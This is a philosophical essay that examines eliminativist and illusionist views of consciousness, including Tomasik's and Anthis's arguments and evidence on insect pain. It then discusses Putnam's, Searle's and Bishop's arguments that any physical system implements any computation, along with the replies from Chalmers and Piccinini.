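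Tomasik is blunter later in the essay. By 2015 he was leaning towards the view of Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, that it would be best to stop using the word "consciousness" altogether. He now writes: "So there, I said it: Consciousness doesn't exist." In Irvine and Sprevak's terms, he has moved from giving up the concept of consciousness to denying that consciousness exists. His reason is partly educational. He had found that self-described reductionists often slip back into property dualism, the view that experience is an additional, non-physical property of physical things. He compares eliminativism to training wheels, which people can use until they are able to be reductionists without slipping back into dualism.

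Tomasik may have changed only his wording. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) argues that our ordinary concept of phenomenal consciousness is not the concept of a function, since otherwise the hard problem would hardly trouble anyone. So someone who says consciousness exists only as a function is denying what the ordinary concept is about. By this standard, Tomasik was already denying consciousness in 2014.

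Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, objects to the blunt claim that "consciousness doesn't exist". He thinks eliminativists usually build some dubious property into consciousness, such as being irreducible or impossible to doubt, and then deny that anything has it. Tomasik does say he is denying consciousness in the "robust Chalmers kind of way". If the ordinary word doesn't imply any such property, as Schwitzgebel holds, Tomasik's earlier wording was accurate and the blunt claim is an overstatement.

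### The argument from belief

Tomasik says that he first came round to eliminativism in 2009 by asking why people believe they are conscious. For someone looking at an apple, the causes run roughly like this:

light from the apple → processing in the eye and visual cortex → integration across the brain → the belief "I have qualia" → the words "I have qualia"

Many scientifically minded people think that the right kind of integration also creates consciousness, which Tomasik marks with a yellow star on his diagram. He proposes to remove the star and keep everything else. The neurons fire as before, so the person still believes and insists that she has qualia. Her reason for adding the star was that belief, and the rest of the diagram explains the belief without the star.

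Tomasik imagines a brain whose parts send one another text messages. The visual system sends a record that lists a dog in the centre, a maple tree on the left and a park bench on the right, and includes a line saying that the image appears unified. The part that handles wordless thought reads this line and concludes that the visual field is unified, whether or not anything has assembled a unified picture. Tomasik expects real brains to work quite differently, but he uses the example to argue that we could trace the steps that lead a brain to such a conclusion without mentioning qualia.

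The argument resembles Frankish's comparison with belief in UFOs. It doesn't prove that there is no star, since a thing can exist without causing anyone's belief in it. Tomasik therefore adds an appeal to simplicity in another essay at Reducing Suffering. He argues that people will feel that there is a gap between brain processes and experience whether or not the gap is real. We need only suppose a single mistake in human thinking if the gap is an illusion, but we need further laws matching experiences to physical states if it is real.

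Jonathan Erhardt, who discussed the essay with him, objected that it would be simpler still to suppose that nothing exists and that we are mistaken about everything. Tomasik replied that this would require many mistakes, including one to explain why chairs feel solid and another to explain why the moon seems to rise. A full list would be about as complicated as physics. Someone who denies qualia can still use brain processing to explain why we distinguish colours and tastes as we do, and so has to posit only one mistake.

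Erhardt also pointed out that people are usually right when they notice a gap of this kind. A complete description of the Earth does not imply that there is a moon, and we correctly conclude that the moon is something in addition to the Earth. Tomasik called this a good point but answered that all non-reductive explanations of consciousness strike him as absurd. That is stronger evidence about his intuitions than about whether this particular gap is real.

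Chalmers breaks arguments of this kind into two premises. The first is that some correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness. The second is that if so, those beliefs are unjustified. He replies that much depends on what "independent" means. A physicist could explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by describing particles, light and nerve cells, without mentioning tables. Your belief is still justified, because those particles make up the table and cause you to believe in it. An explanation debunks a belief only if the thing believed in plays no part in the explanation, even under another description.

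Chalmers sees several ways consciousness could play a part in our beliefs about it. It might be what carries out the processes that neuroscientists describe from the outside. An experience might also be a component of the belief about it, so that removing the experience would change the belief. And even if consciousness causes none of our beliefs, he thinks that direct acquaintance with it could justify them. Tomasik replies that acquaintance would not help a person's physical brain, which would produce the same speech and behavior without it.

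Balog (2023), a physicalist, gives a similar answer in *The Abolition of Phenomena*. She argues that when a woman attends to her excitement and thinks about it, the feeling is part of the thought, so the thought could not occur without it. Balog also takes the feeling to be a brain state. On her view, the star is already part of the processing in the diagram, and nobody can remove it while keeping everything else the same.

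Tomasik would say that Balog is either offering a definition or is a property dualist without realising it. But in July 2017 he added a note to the essay at Reducing Suffering, admitting that he had wrongly treated type-B physicalists as a single group. He now accepted that some of them sensibly explain the apparent gap by the peculiar way people think about their own experiences. Balog is one of these physicalists, so Tomasik's argument has much less force against her than against a dualist.

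An illusionist can still ask how Balog knows that the thought contains the feeling. If she knows by introspection, she is relying on the faculty whose accuracy is in dispute. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish similarly says that critics beg the question when they appeal to the evident reality of experience. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) is a longer reply to people who think they can reject illusionism, however good the arguments for it, simply because it is obvious that we have experiences.

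The argument works best against someone who thinks the brain could do all the same things without consciousness. Chalmers admits to some discomfort here, because if the structure of the brain explains nearly everything we are inclined to say about consciousness, it seems lucky that what we say is true. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, develops a different form of this worry and considers illusionism as one response.

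### Sentience as a classification

Tomasik thinks it helps to practise looking at minds from what Dennett calls the "physical stance", thinking only of moving atoms, flowing ions and connections between cells. Ordinarily we think of a creature as having feelings, an attitude Tomasik calls the "phenomenal stance", borrowing the term from Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack. A person seems conscious from the phenomenal stance and an insect perhaps does not, but from the physical stance they are more like a racing car and a toy car, which differ in size and ability but share some features.

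Tomasik does not recommend the physical stance alone. Someone who saw brains only as mechanisms might start to value the most intricate or beautiful ones, and he thinks nobody can appreciate how bad torture is without imagining being the victim.

From the physical stance, Tomasik sees no further fact about whether a program is "really" conscious, just as he sees none about whether a rock used for a picnic is really a table. He compares "conscious" with "just". People disagree about what justice is, but once they settle on a definition, they have to study a society to find out how just it is. Similarly, if we decided that suffering requires a brain to represent its own painful signals to itself, he says it would still be an open factual question whether an insect's brain does this.

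Tomasik thinks we choose which algorithms to count as conscious, but here he treats it as a matter of fact which algorithms a physical system runs. He isn't wholly consistent about this, since in the same essay he gives a tiny amount of moral weight to strained interpretations on which the particles in a rock run such an algorithm.

Tomasik calls the attribution of consciousness a projection, even when people attribute it to themselves. He thinks the brain has something like a classifier for subjects of experience, which responds overwhelmingly to the brain's own activity and quite readily to other people and higher animals. With insects and computers, we usually have to compare features deliberately, and people may weigh those features differently without any of them having missed a fact.

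Adriano Mannino, a friend of Tomasik's, objected that he knows what pain is because he sometimes has it, and that "pain" simply means that experience. Tomasik answered that we can define "electron" by pointing to one because all electrons are identical. Since no two minds are identical, a person who points to her own pain has not yet said how similar another creature's state must be to count as pain. Mannino also argued that if he swapped the words "pain" and "pleasure" when describing someone's behaviour, that person would think he was wrong about something, not just speaking oddly. Tomasik replied that these words carry a moral demand, without which the dispute would be trivial, though Mannino could fairly say that the demand exists because pain hurts.

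### Pain in insects

In 2014 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues made a table showing which groups of animals meet various criteria for pain. They concluded that many animals can experience pain-like states, though nobody can be completely certain of this for any species. Tomasik found the table very helpful but thought the conclusion was wrongheaded. Sneddon and colleagues treat the animals' responses as evidence of pain, which may or may not be present. Tomasik thinks the responses are part of what we mean by "pain", so he says we should describe what insects' nervous systems do instead of asking whether insects feel pain.

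Tomasik concedes that it can make sense to be unsure whether an insect feels pain, even when we know a lot about how it behaves. Outward behaviour is a guide to the processing that matters most, but that processing happens deep inside an animal's brain, where it is hard to inspect. Enough study of the brain could in principle remove this uncertainty.

In *Which Stimuli Are Painful to Invertebrates?* (2017), Tomasik applies this approach to the evidence. Fruit flies have nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to damaging stimuli, though people sometimes argue that insects lack them and so can't feel pain. Lacking them wouldn't rule out pain anyway, since an insult can hurt a person without activating any nociceptors. In experiments, fruit flies also learn to avoid heat and electric shocks. On the other hand, entomologists have seen an insect press a crushed foot to the ground as hard as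 ever, and a locust keep feeding while a mantis ate it.

Julia Groening and colleagues tested injured honeybees in 2017. They put a clip on one leg of some bees, cut off part of a leg from others, and let them choose between plain sugar solution and sugar solution with morphine. Neither group showed a stronger preference for morphine than uninjured bees did. Tomasik doesn't consider this conclusive, because chickens with newly trimmed beaks peck gently, as if their beaks were sore, yet in one study they ate no more of a feed containing painkiller than other chickens did. He suggests testing whether a bee that loses a leg in the presence of a certain smell later avoids that smell. He tentatively concludes that insects plausibly suffer from some stimuli, such as heat, and perhaps not from others, such as leg injuries.

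This sounds much like the work of someone who believes in a hidden fact about pain. Fischer (2025), in *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, describes research that estimates how likely various species are to feel pain. In one experiment the essay describes, genetically altered flies went 18 hours without food and then received a liquid containing capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. They sipped it, ran away and rubbed their mouthparts, and eventually starved rather than eat it. Fischer asks whether this was pain or only nociception.

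Tomasik could ask the same question if it meant whether the signal affected the rest of the fly's processing or only set off a reflex. Once biologists had traced every signal in the fly's brain, someone who believes in a hidden property could still put the probability of pain at 60 per cent, but Tomasik would have nothing left to be uncertain about. He would only have to decide what to call pain and how much to care.

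### Anthis and the vagueness of "conscious"

Jacy Reese Anthis, a researcher at the University of Chicago and the Sentience Institute, reaches a similar result by a different route. Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, complains that philosophers of mind mostly trade intuitions and analogies, and offers an argument meant to depend on neither. It runs as follows:

1. The common definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like to be" something, are imprecise.
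2. When people ask whether a computer program is conscious, they assume a precise property that it either has or lacks, or has to some degree.
3. A property exists only if someone with all relevant knowledge and power could sort things by whether, and how far, they have it.
4. Nobody could sort things in this way by an imprecise definition, so consciousness, as people commonly define it, does not exist.

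Anthis accepts that you can notice your own experience and refer to it, which he calls "consciousness-as-self-reference". He denies "consciousness-as-property", a property that you, a bat and a program might share. Suppose he shows you a page of shapes, points to one and calls it a baltad, a word he has just made up with no definition in mind. You know that this shape is a baltad, but no amount of study will tell you which of the others are. He thinks that your own experience likewise gives you a single example of consciousness and no rule for extending it to other cases.

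A realist will say that nature can supply the rule for what a word applies to. People pointed at lumps of gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and many philosophers hold that the word already applied to one element and not to similar-looking metals. Anthis thinks people first had to decide what gold was. David Papineau, whom he quotes, thinks our concept of pain is vague but that nothing is vague about "how it is for the octopus itself". If Papineau is right, an imprecise definition shows that we haven't said clearly what we are asking about, not that there is nothing to ask about. Anthis grants that his argument rests on whether we accept the intuition that consciousness exists, so he hasn't avoided relying on intuitions.

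Anthis's argument also depends heavily on his definition of existence, which he admits is one choice among several. He accepts that wetness, brightness and life don't exist by this definition either, but adds that they exist in the looser everyday sense, as clusters of similar things. He says he wouldn't object if people spoke of consciousness only in that sense. In the terms used earlier, his argument supports indeterminacy more clearly than non-existence.

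Anthis agrees with Tomasik that we should ask which capacities a creature has and which of them we care about. But Tomasik argues from the causes of belief and from what he considers a simpler physical picture, whereas Anthis doesn't assume physicalism. He says that if scientists discovered a non-physical mental substance, we would still have to decide whether to classify it as conscious. Anthis also suggests keeping the word "consciousness" for now, while Tomasik has leaned towards dropping it since 2015.

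Anthis differs from Dennett, who thinks that what needs explaining is how experience seems. Anthis calls himself an illusionist, but he regards the question of whether we are conscious or only seem to be as a verbal dispute that depends on how one defines experience. Dennett also denied that there is a precise moment of consciousness, because there is no point in the brain that processing must reach to become conscious. Anthis could deny it simply because the word "consciousness" is vague.

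Anthis's list of what "consciousness" vaguely refers to includes reinforcement learning, mood-like states and the integration of mental processes. He treats whether a honeybee has these capacities as an ordinary scientific question. But they have borderline cases too, and so does running a particular algorithm, as with the worn chip that sometimes skips a step. If imprecision is enough to show that consciousness doesn't exist, Anthis needs to explain why it doesn't show the same about these capacities.

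## The argument that any physical object runs any algorithm

Vagueness affects only borderline cases, such as the worn chip, but Hilary Putnam's argument threatens the clear cases too. Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, credit Putnam as perhaps the first philosopher to propose that mental states are functional states, specifically computational ones. Twenty years later he turned against the idea. In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". Nearly everything is an open system, meaning that its surroundings can affect it, so if the proof works, a rock runs whatever algorithm a brain runs.

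### Automata and mappings

A finite automaton is a simple abstract machine. You specify one by listing its states and saying which state follows each. For example, an automaton with two states might have the rule that B follows A and A follows B, so it runs A, B, A, B, and so on. Some automata also take input. The mathematician Alan Turing described a machine with an arm that jumps to the next of three positions at every tick of a clock, unless a brake holds it still. The brake is the input, and it determines which of two possible states comes next. Real computers have finite memories, so in principle they are finite automata too, though with an enormous number of states.

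Putnam also needed an account of when a physical object implements an automaton. He relied on what philosophers now call the simple mapping account, though he never stated it explicitly. In the version Schweizer defends in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, a physical system performs a computation if and only if some mapping from its physical states to computational states makes the physical transitions match the computational ones. The account doesn't restrict which mapping a person may choose.

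A good reason to be this generous is that people can run the same program on electronic circuits, on Victorian gears and levers, or with pencil and paper. Schweizer adds a machine that uses rolls of toilet paper as its tape and beer cans as the symbol 1. These systems share no physical property that could explain why they all run the program. They share only a structure, which we can describe once we say which physical states stand for which symbols. Even in ordinary electronics, that choice is a convention. The computer scientist Mark Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, points out that one common type of chip uses 5 volts for "true" and 0 volts for "false", while a standard for connecting devices uses negative voltages for "true" and positive ones for "false".

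### Putnam's proof

Putnam considers an arbitrary object, such as a rock, over an arbitrary period, such as 12:00 to 12:07. He assumes that the rock's total state, meaning its physical make-up in perfect detail, never repeats, because every open system receives radiation and gravitational signals from natural clocks that leave it slightly different at each moment. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, suspects there are exceptions, since signals from several sources might cancel out. But he accepts the assumption for the sake of argument, because the result would still be strong if it covered only objects that never repeat a state.

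Putnam then divides the seven minutes into seven intervals and groups together all the total states that the rock passes through in each. This gives seven physical states, s1 to s7, which cannot overlap because no total state recurs. Suppose the automaton has to run A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Putnam counts the rock as being in A whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and as being in B whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6. The rock then goes through the required sequence. The same method works for any other automaton without input, because we can work out the automaton's run first and then group the rock's states to match.

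Chalmers says some readers misread Putnam's proof when they object that its states change over time. The clock times only help us pick out the physical states, and each state keeps its label whenever it occurs.

A shorter example shows how much freedom the mapping allows. Suppose an object passes through four distinct states, p1 to p4, as the warming rock did. If A means "p1 or p3" and B means "p2 or p4", the object has run A, B, A, B. But we can label each of the four states in two ways, so there are 2⁴ = 16 labellings, and each one gives a different sequence. Here are four of them:

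| States that count as A | States that count as B | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| p1, p3 | p2, p4 | A, B, A, B |
| p1 | p2, p3, p4 | A, B, B, B |
| p1, p2 | p3, p4 | A, A, B, B |
| p1, p2, p3, p4 | none | A, A, A, A |

The sixteen labellings cover every sequence of that length, so they include every run that a two-state automaton could produce in four steps. Only six could come from an automaton without input. In the other ten, such as A, A, B, B, one state has two different successors. Adding a brake like Turing's makes all sixteen possible, one for each combination of a starting state and three brake settings.

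The example also shows why Putnam needs an object that is never in the same state twice. If p3 were the same state as p1, and p4 the same as p2, any mapping would have to give p3 the same label as p1 and p4 the same label as p2, so only four of the sixteen sequences would be possible.

Hemmo and Shenker describe an object with eight states. During the same physical history, it runs 10101010 under one assignment of 0s and 1s to its states and 11110000 under another. They add that the possible states of a physical system form a continuum, so there are infinitely many ways to divide them up before anyone labels them. Even a single particle in a box has enough states for the argument.

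### A wall, five molecules and a bag of popcorn

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) reached a similar conclusion without a proof. He told an audience of philosophers that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a 1980s word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

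Searle's wall example replaces Putnam's toy automaton with WordStar, a commercial word processor. It also depends on the wall being large enough that some pattern in the movements of its parts matches the program's structure. Searle doesn't explain how to find that pattern, however, and WordStar responds to keystrokes, which Putnam's rock did not have to do. Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, but his deeper objection was that computation exists only relative to an observer.

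Tomasik spells out a mapping for Searle's example. He uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one square at a time. If the machine uses only three squares, five numbers describe it completely at any moment: the three symbols, the machine's internal state and the position of its reading head. Tomasik pairs these numbers with five gas molecules and stipulates what each molecule's exact position means at each of three moments. For instance, when molecule 3 is at (2.402347, 4.12384, 0.283001), the third square counts as containing a 0.

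Putnam's mapping labels only the state of the rock as a whole, whereas a real computer has separate parts that do separate jobs. Tomasik's example answers this possible objection by giving each part of the Turing machine its own molecule. But the mapping requires fifteen separate stipulations, one for each molecule at each moment, and together they specify everything the machine does. The same gas could be mapped equally well to any other fifteen values.

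Johnson (2017) gives the popcorn example in *Against Functionalism*, a critique of the research group that published Tomasik's essay on eliminativism. Under one mapping, the moving kernels in a bag of popcorn run a word processor, and under another they run the algorithm of a person in agony. The example adds nothing to the mathematics, but it makes the problem a moral one, because someone who thinks suffering is an algorithm and wants to prevent suffering needs to know whether shaking the bag is wrong. Johnson also argues more broadly that functionalism cannot define suffering in a way that would settle such disagreements.

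### One run, no input, and a mapping made afterwards

Putnam's construction proves less than his theorem states, because it matches the rock's states to only one run of the automaton, which Chalmers calls a trace. An automaton's rules also cover states that a given run never reaches. Suppose that A and B alternate, and that C leads to D and D leads to E. A run that starts in A never reaches C, so nothing in the rock's seven minutes corresponds to what the automaton would do from C. Every system that implements this automaton will go through A, B, A, B if it starts in A, but going through that sequence is not enough to show that a system implements the automaton.

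Chalmers found that this gap is easy to close for automata without input. The object needs a part that works as a reliable clock and another that works as a dial, staying in whatever position someone sets it. Marks on a rock can serve as the dial. We can then use the second dial position for a run that starts in C, and further positions for any remaining states. Chalmers accepts that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input. He concludes that such automata, which can only follow a fixed sequence of states, are too simple to model a mind.

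Input makes a much bigger difference. What a brain or a word processor does next depends on its input, and the number of possible input histories grows exponentially with time. The two-state machine with a brake has eight possible series of brake settings over three ticks, about a million over twenty, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe over three hundred. A mapping of Putnam's kind would need separate physical states for each history. According to Bishop, this is why Chalmers concluded that an object would very soon have to be larger than the known universe to implement even a simple automaton with input.

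Putnam made a more limited claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He argued that an object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them. This would not imply that a rock has a mind, but it would imply that what happens between a creature's senses and its behaviour makes no difference to which of these automata it implements. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists in behaving in certain ways.

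We also cannot list the states that count as A until we know which states the object goes through. When the object reaches p5, the mapping has no label for that state, and to extend it we must first work out by other means what the automaton does next. So the rock is useless as a computer. An online reply, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, argues that all three examples fail on grounds of computational complexity. The simple mapping account, however, requires only that a mapping exist, even if it is hard to find and the computer is useless.

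Schweizer distinguishes the claim that every object runs every program from the weaker claim that every object runs a great many. He takes no side on the first, but thinks the second is far harder to deny and nearly as damaging. He argues that if a system has even two equally good interpretations, there is no objective fact about which computation it is "actually" performing. This conclusion needs a further premise, because the system might be performing both computations, just as Chalmers's desktop machine runs a text editor and a clock.

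### Dancing with pixies

Putnam gave up the computational theory rather than grant the rock a mind. He thought that living things do have a functional organisation, but the trouble, he wrote, was that "they have too many". Hemmo and Shenker call the consequence for brains the many-minds problem. If your brain runs many computations at once, and several of them are the kind that makes a mind, then you should have several minds, though you seem to have only one.

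Bishop directs the argument at experience in particular. He first set it out in *Dancing with pixies* (2002), and he concedes there that he is not trying to show that a rock implements a whole automaton. A single run is enough for his purpose. The argument, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021), goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a robot has a certain experience purely because its program goes through a certain series of states.
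2. Once we know the robot's input over that period, we can ignore the branches that its program did not take. What remains is a single list of states.
3. Any open physical system goes through a list of states that never repeats, so some mapping turns its history into the robot's.
4. A rock therefore has the robot's experience, and so does every other open system.
5. This is too implausible to believe, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

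Turing's machine illustrates the second step. If the brake is on for the first tick and off afterwards, the machine stays in its first state for one tick and then cycles through all three. A digital counter that goes from 000000 to 000005 will match this run if we label both 000000 and 000001 as the first state and each later reading as the state the machine is in at that point. The pixies in Bishop's title are the little consciousnesses that would exist everywhere if matching a run in this way were enough for experience.

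Searle had proposed a similar mapping, made after the event, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter dismissed as "not science". Bishop answers by imagining that we reset the robot to its starting state and give it the same input again. We now know its run in advance, but it goes through the same states as before, so whatever it felt the first time it should feel again. We still cannot know the rock's states in advance, because they will be different the second time, so Bishop has to imagine a "Tea God" who can predict every future state of a cup of tea.

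Peter Fletcher, a computer scientist at Keele University, raised another objection. He argued that giving the right answer once is not enough for a machine to recognise the strings of a language, because recognition depends on what the machine would have done with other strings. Bishop agrees about recognition, which he regards as a functional property, but he sees nothing in the idea of having an experience that requires a system to get other cases right.

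That reply assumes that experience is something other than a function, which an eliminativist will not accept. If "pain" is a word for certain abilities, such as learning to avoid whatever caused an injury, then being in pain is much like recognising a string, and a single matching run is not enough for either.

A strong illusionist such as Frankish can accept Bishop's conclusion. If nothing has phenomenal experience, then neither running a program nor having a living brain produces it. Frankish rejects the unstated premise that we have phenomenal experience, which something other than computation must then explain. Tomasik objects to the fifth step instead. Any large enough chunk of matter contains the shape of a table, if we imagine the right boundaries, yet nobody concludes that being a table has nothing to do with shape. Likewise, on his view, saying that a rock runs a pain algorithm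 under some contrived mapping does not attribute a hidden feeling to it, so the statement is harmless. Bishop could answer that whether he is in pain does not depend on how anyone interprets his physical states, but this is true only if there is a further fact about his pain, which Tomasik denies.

Denying phenomenal facts does not affect Putnam's proof, because none of its steps is about experience. We can also restate Bishop's argument with "seems to itself to be in pain" in place of "is in pain". Frankish suggests that seeming to be in pain may consist in how a creature's states interact. If a series of states that matched the creature's under some mapping were enough for this, the cup of tea would also have the illusion of pain. An illusionist who finds this absurd would have to say, as Chalmers does, which mappings do not count.

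## Conditions on running an algorithm, and what they leave undecided

Putnam's mapping gives a single label to states of the rock that may have nothing else in common. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groups of physical states. Without such a line, banning mappings like Putnam's would leave no objective fact about which things have minds. Chalmers instead looks at what the system would have done under different conditions.

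### What the system would have done

On Chalmers's account, a system follows an automaton's rule that B follows A only if, whenever it is in a state labelled A, however it got there, it must go on to a state labelled B. It is not enough that B followed A on one occasion. He compares this with the law of gravity. If two bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of something unusual in their surroundings, that would not be a law.

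Putnam's rock fails this test because its single run leaves some of the automaton's rules unused, and because the rock might have passed into an unlabeled state if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03. Putnam had already answered a similar objection by saying that claims about what would have happened depend on which possible worlds we count as similar to ours, and that similarity is even vaguer than the notion we are trying to explain. Chalmers replies that his condition does not involve similarity, because it covers all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in a given state.

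Even so, a rock with the clock and dial described earlier passes the test for any automaton without input. If A and B alternate, while C leads to D, D to E, and E back to C, we can label the combinations of clock reading and dial position like this:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | E | C |

The dial is at 1, so the rock goes through A, B, A, B. If someone had set it to 2, the rock would have gone through C, D, E, C. From any labelled state, the clock takes the rock to the correct next state whatever the weather, provided that the clock never runs out of readings. Chalmers thinks such automata are too simple to model a mind because cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way, whereas a wind-up toy can only go through a fixed series of states.

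Once an automaton takes input, each state needs the right successor for every input the system might receive, and a clock and a dial are no longer enough. But a system can still meet this condition too easily if it also records all its inputs. Each history of inputs then leaves it in a different state, which we can map to the state the automaton would be in after the same inputs. Chalmers describes one machine that prints zero whatever number it receives, and another that checks whether the number is prime and then prints zero either way. With a dial and an input record attached, the first machine implements the second, although it never checks whether a number is prime. If minds were automata of this kind, any two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera.

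Chalmers therefore proposes a different kind of automaton, the combinatorial-state automaton. Its state has separate parts, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape, and its rules specify how each part changes in response to the others. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require. An automaton made of 100 on-off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. The system would have to change as the rules specify from any of them, including those it never reaches.

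A record of the inputs is no longer enough. Suppose the rules make the first switch copy the second. If each region records only the inputs and its own past, the first region will go into the same state whatever the second is doing, so no labelling of its states can make it copy the second. Each region would have to record the states of all the others as well. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step, making them about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe.

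Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system could pass in this way, but he admits that his definition is imperfect. The gigantic record-keeper still satisfies it, and he thinks it should not. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but does not work out what "uniform" means. The definition may also exclude too much, since many real computers move data around in memory and so have no fixed region for each part. But he cannot drop the requirement for separate regions, because if the parts could overlap in any way, the new automata would be as easy to implement as the old ones.

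### Branches that a program never takes

Many people find it odd that something a system never does could affect whether it has an experience. In an essay at Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines running a complex Python program, R, that is conscious by Chalmers's standard, on a known input, X. A programmer could hard-code the values that R's variables will take, which gives R′, and then delete every branch that R′ does not use on X, which gives R″. R and R″ go through roughly the same steps on X, apart from some overhead, but Chalmers's condition suggests that R″ is less conscious.

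Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes the same objection with a robot that looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. Bishop deletes the unused branches one at a time, until the robot's program is a single fixed series of states. If the first robot had a vivid experience of red and the last has none, the experience must have faded or vanished during the deletions. But each deletion removes only states that the robot would not have entered anyway. Bishop finds it implausible that code the computer never executes could influence what the robot feels.

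Chalmers objects that the first robot is sensitive to its input, while the last acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies by breaking the link between the first robot's camera and its image memory, so that the memory always holds a picture of a red square. The robot can no longer respond to what is in front of it, but its program reads the same data and runs exactly as before, so he sees no reason why its experience should change.

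This reply is weaker than the pruning argument, because the damaged robot still has all its branches. If an engineer wrote a green square into its memory, the robot would report green. Chalmers deals with a similar case, a blind, deaf and paralysed person, by drawing the system's boundary further in. She receives little or no input from her senses, but stimulating her visual cortex would still change her internal state in the right way. The same is true of Bishop's damaged robot, but not of the fully pruned one. Chalmers notes that in 1989 Tim Maudlin raised a problem related to the pruning argument, and says that it needs separate treatment.

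The objection assumes that the experience of red is something that happens in the robot and could stay the same or fade as the robot's abilities change. Without that assumption, the deletions are easy to describe. The first robot could have reported many colours, and each later robot can do a little less, until the last can report only red. Similarly, removing a building's fire escape makes the building less safe even on a day without a fire, because safety depends partly on what would happen if there were one. We can explain this without supposing that the unused staircase affects some inner property of safety. Tomasik writes, "At times like these I'm glad to be an eliminativist about qualia", and adds that a type-B physicalist would face serious difficulties.

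An eliminativist still has to decide whether to use "seeing red" for a set of abilities, most of which R″ has lost, or for the steps that actually take place, nearly all of which R″ has kept. Tomasik shares Bishop's doubts about requiring the unused branches, and prefers to let them affect how much weight an interpretation gets. Whether the unused branches do nothing also depends on the hardware. Some processors start on several branches before it is settled which one is needed, then discard the rest. Deleting the unused branches would change what actually happens on such a machine.

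### Whether the mapping does all the work

Computer scientists object to Putnam's kind of mapping for another reason. A waterfall turns each of its possible starting states into a different final state. If someone labels the starting states as chess positions and the final states as good replies, the waterfall counts as playing chess under such a mapping. To use it in a game, we would need one procedure to turn the position on the board into a state of the water, and another to turn the final state into a move. For the moves to be good, these procedures would almost certainly have to compute them, so we could play just as well without the waterfall. A chess computer is different because typing in a position and reading the move off the screen takes no skill at chess.

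Researchers who study how much time and memory different problems require guard against this. They often show that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating the second into the first. If the translator could solve the second problem without help, the translation shows nothing. So when they compare problems that all have fast solutions, they restrict the translator, for example by allowing it very little memory. We could similarly count a system as running an algorithm only if a translator too weak to run that algorithm could convert between the system's states and the algorithm's. That would exclude the rock, Searle's wall and Johnson's popcorn, since their mappings have to spell out the algorithm's whole run.

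The rule depends on a reasonable description of the physical system. Factoring a number would be trivial if people always wrote numbers as products of their prime factors, and a perverse description of the water could likewise include the best chess move. Computer scientists settle on a description before they ask how hard a problem is. A philosopher who wants the algorithm the water runs not to depend on interpretation has to say what makes one description of the water more reasonable than another. The claim that no chess program would benefit from consulting a waterfall is also only a conjecture, though a very plausible one.

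These measures of difficulty are also limited because they apply to large families of cases, such as all possible positions on boards of any size, and tell us little about a single run. The moves of one finished game fit into a kilobyte, and anyone can read them out. The rule therefore needs something like Chalmers's condition that the system would have responded correctly to other inputs, and Bishop could raise the same objection to it.

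The popcorn moves in the same way whether or not anyone writes a mapping down, just as a brain can think before a neuroscientist maps it. This counts against people who go further and say that the computation took place wherever somebody worked out the mapping, and not in the rock. We can map a finite stretch of one program's run by running the program that far, so it doesn't help to argue that a general method of mapping would have to predict which programs eventually stop, which no program can do in every case. The rule about translators avoids these difficulties because how much work a translation would take does not depend on whether anybody does it.

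### Parts with a job to do

Piccinini distinguishes computers from rocks by how they are organised. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process states according to a rule. The rule depends on differences between the states, not on what they are made of, so a circuit and a set of gears can follow the same rule. A rock computes nothing because none of its parts has the function of processing states.

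This raises the question of what gives the parts of a natural object their functions. An engineer can say what a transistor is for, but nobody designed neurons. Critics argue that the account either implies that too many things are computers or can show that brains compute only by assuming it. The Brains Blog's *Mapping robustly, mechanisms out* objects to the requirement that the rule be independent of the material, because material-independent properties exist at every scale.

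Piccinini and Neal Anderson set out stricter conditions in their book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Its reviewer, Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, lists four criteria:

- The mapping must connect physical states or forces with the inputs, states or outputs of the computation, and the system's lawful behaviour must generate the computation's behaviour.
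- Every step of the computation must correspond to a lawful physical change.
- The physical states must carry the same amount of information as the computational states assigned to them.
- Someone must be able to use the system to compute.

Anderson and Piccinini call a computational description weak if it lacks both equal information and usability, robust if it lacks only usability, and strong if it meets all four criteria, as with an ordinary digital computer. They conclude that an argument inspired by Chalmers's work on finite automata yields only a weak description, because the computational and physical states do not carry equal information. In the clock and dial example, you cannot tell from the label A how long the automaton has been running, but you can tell from the physical state behind it, because that state includes the clock reading.

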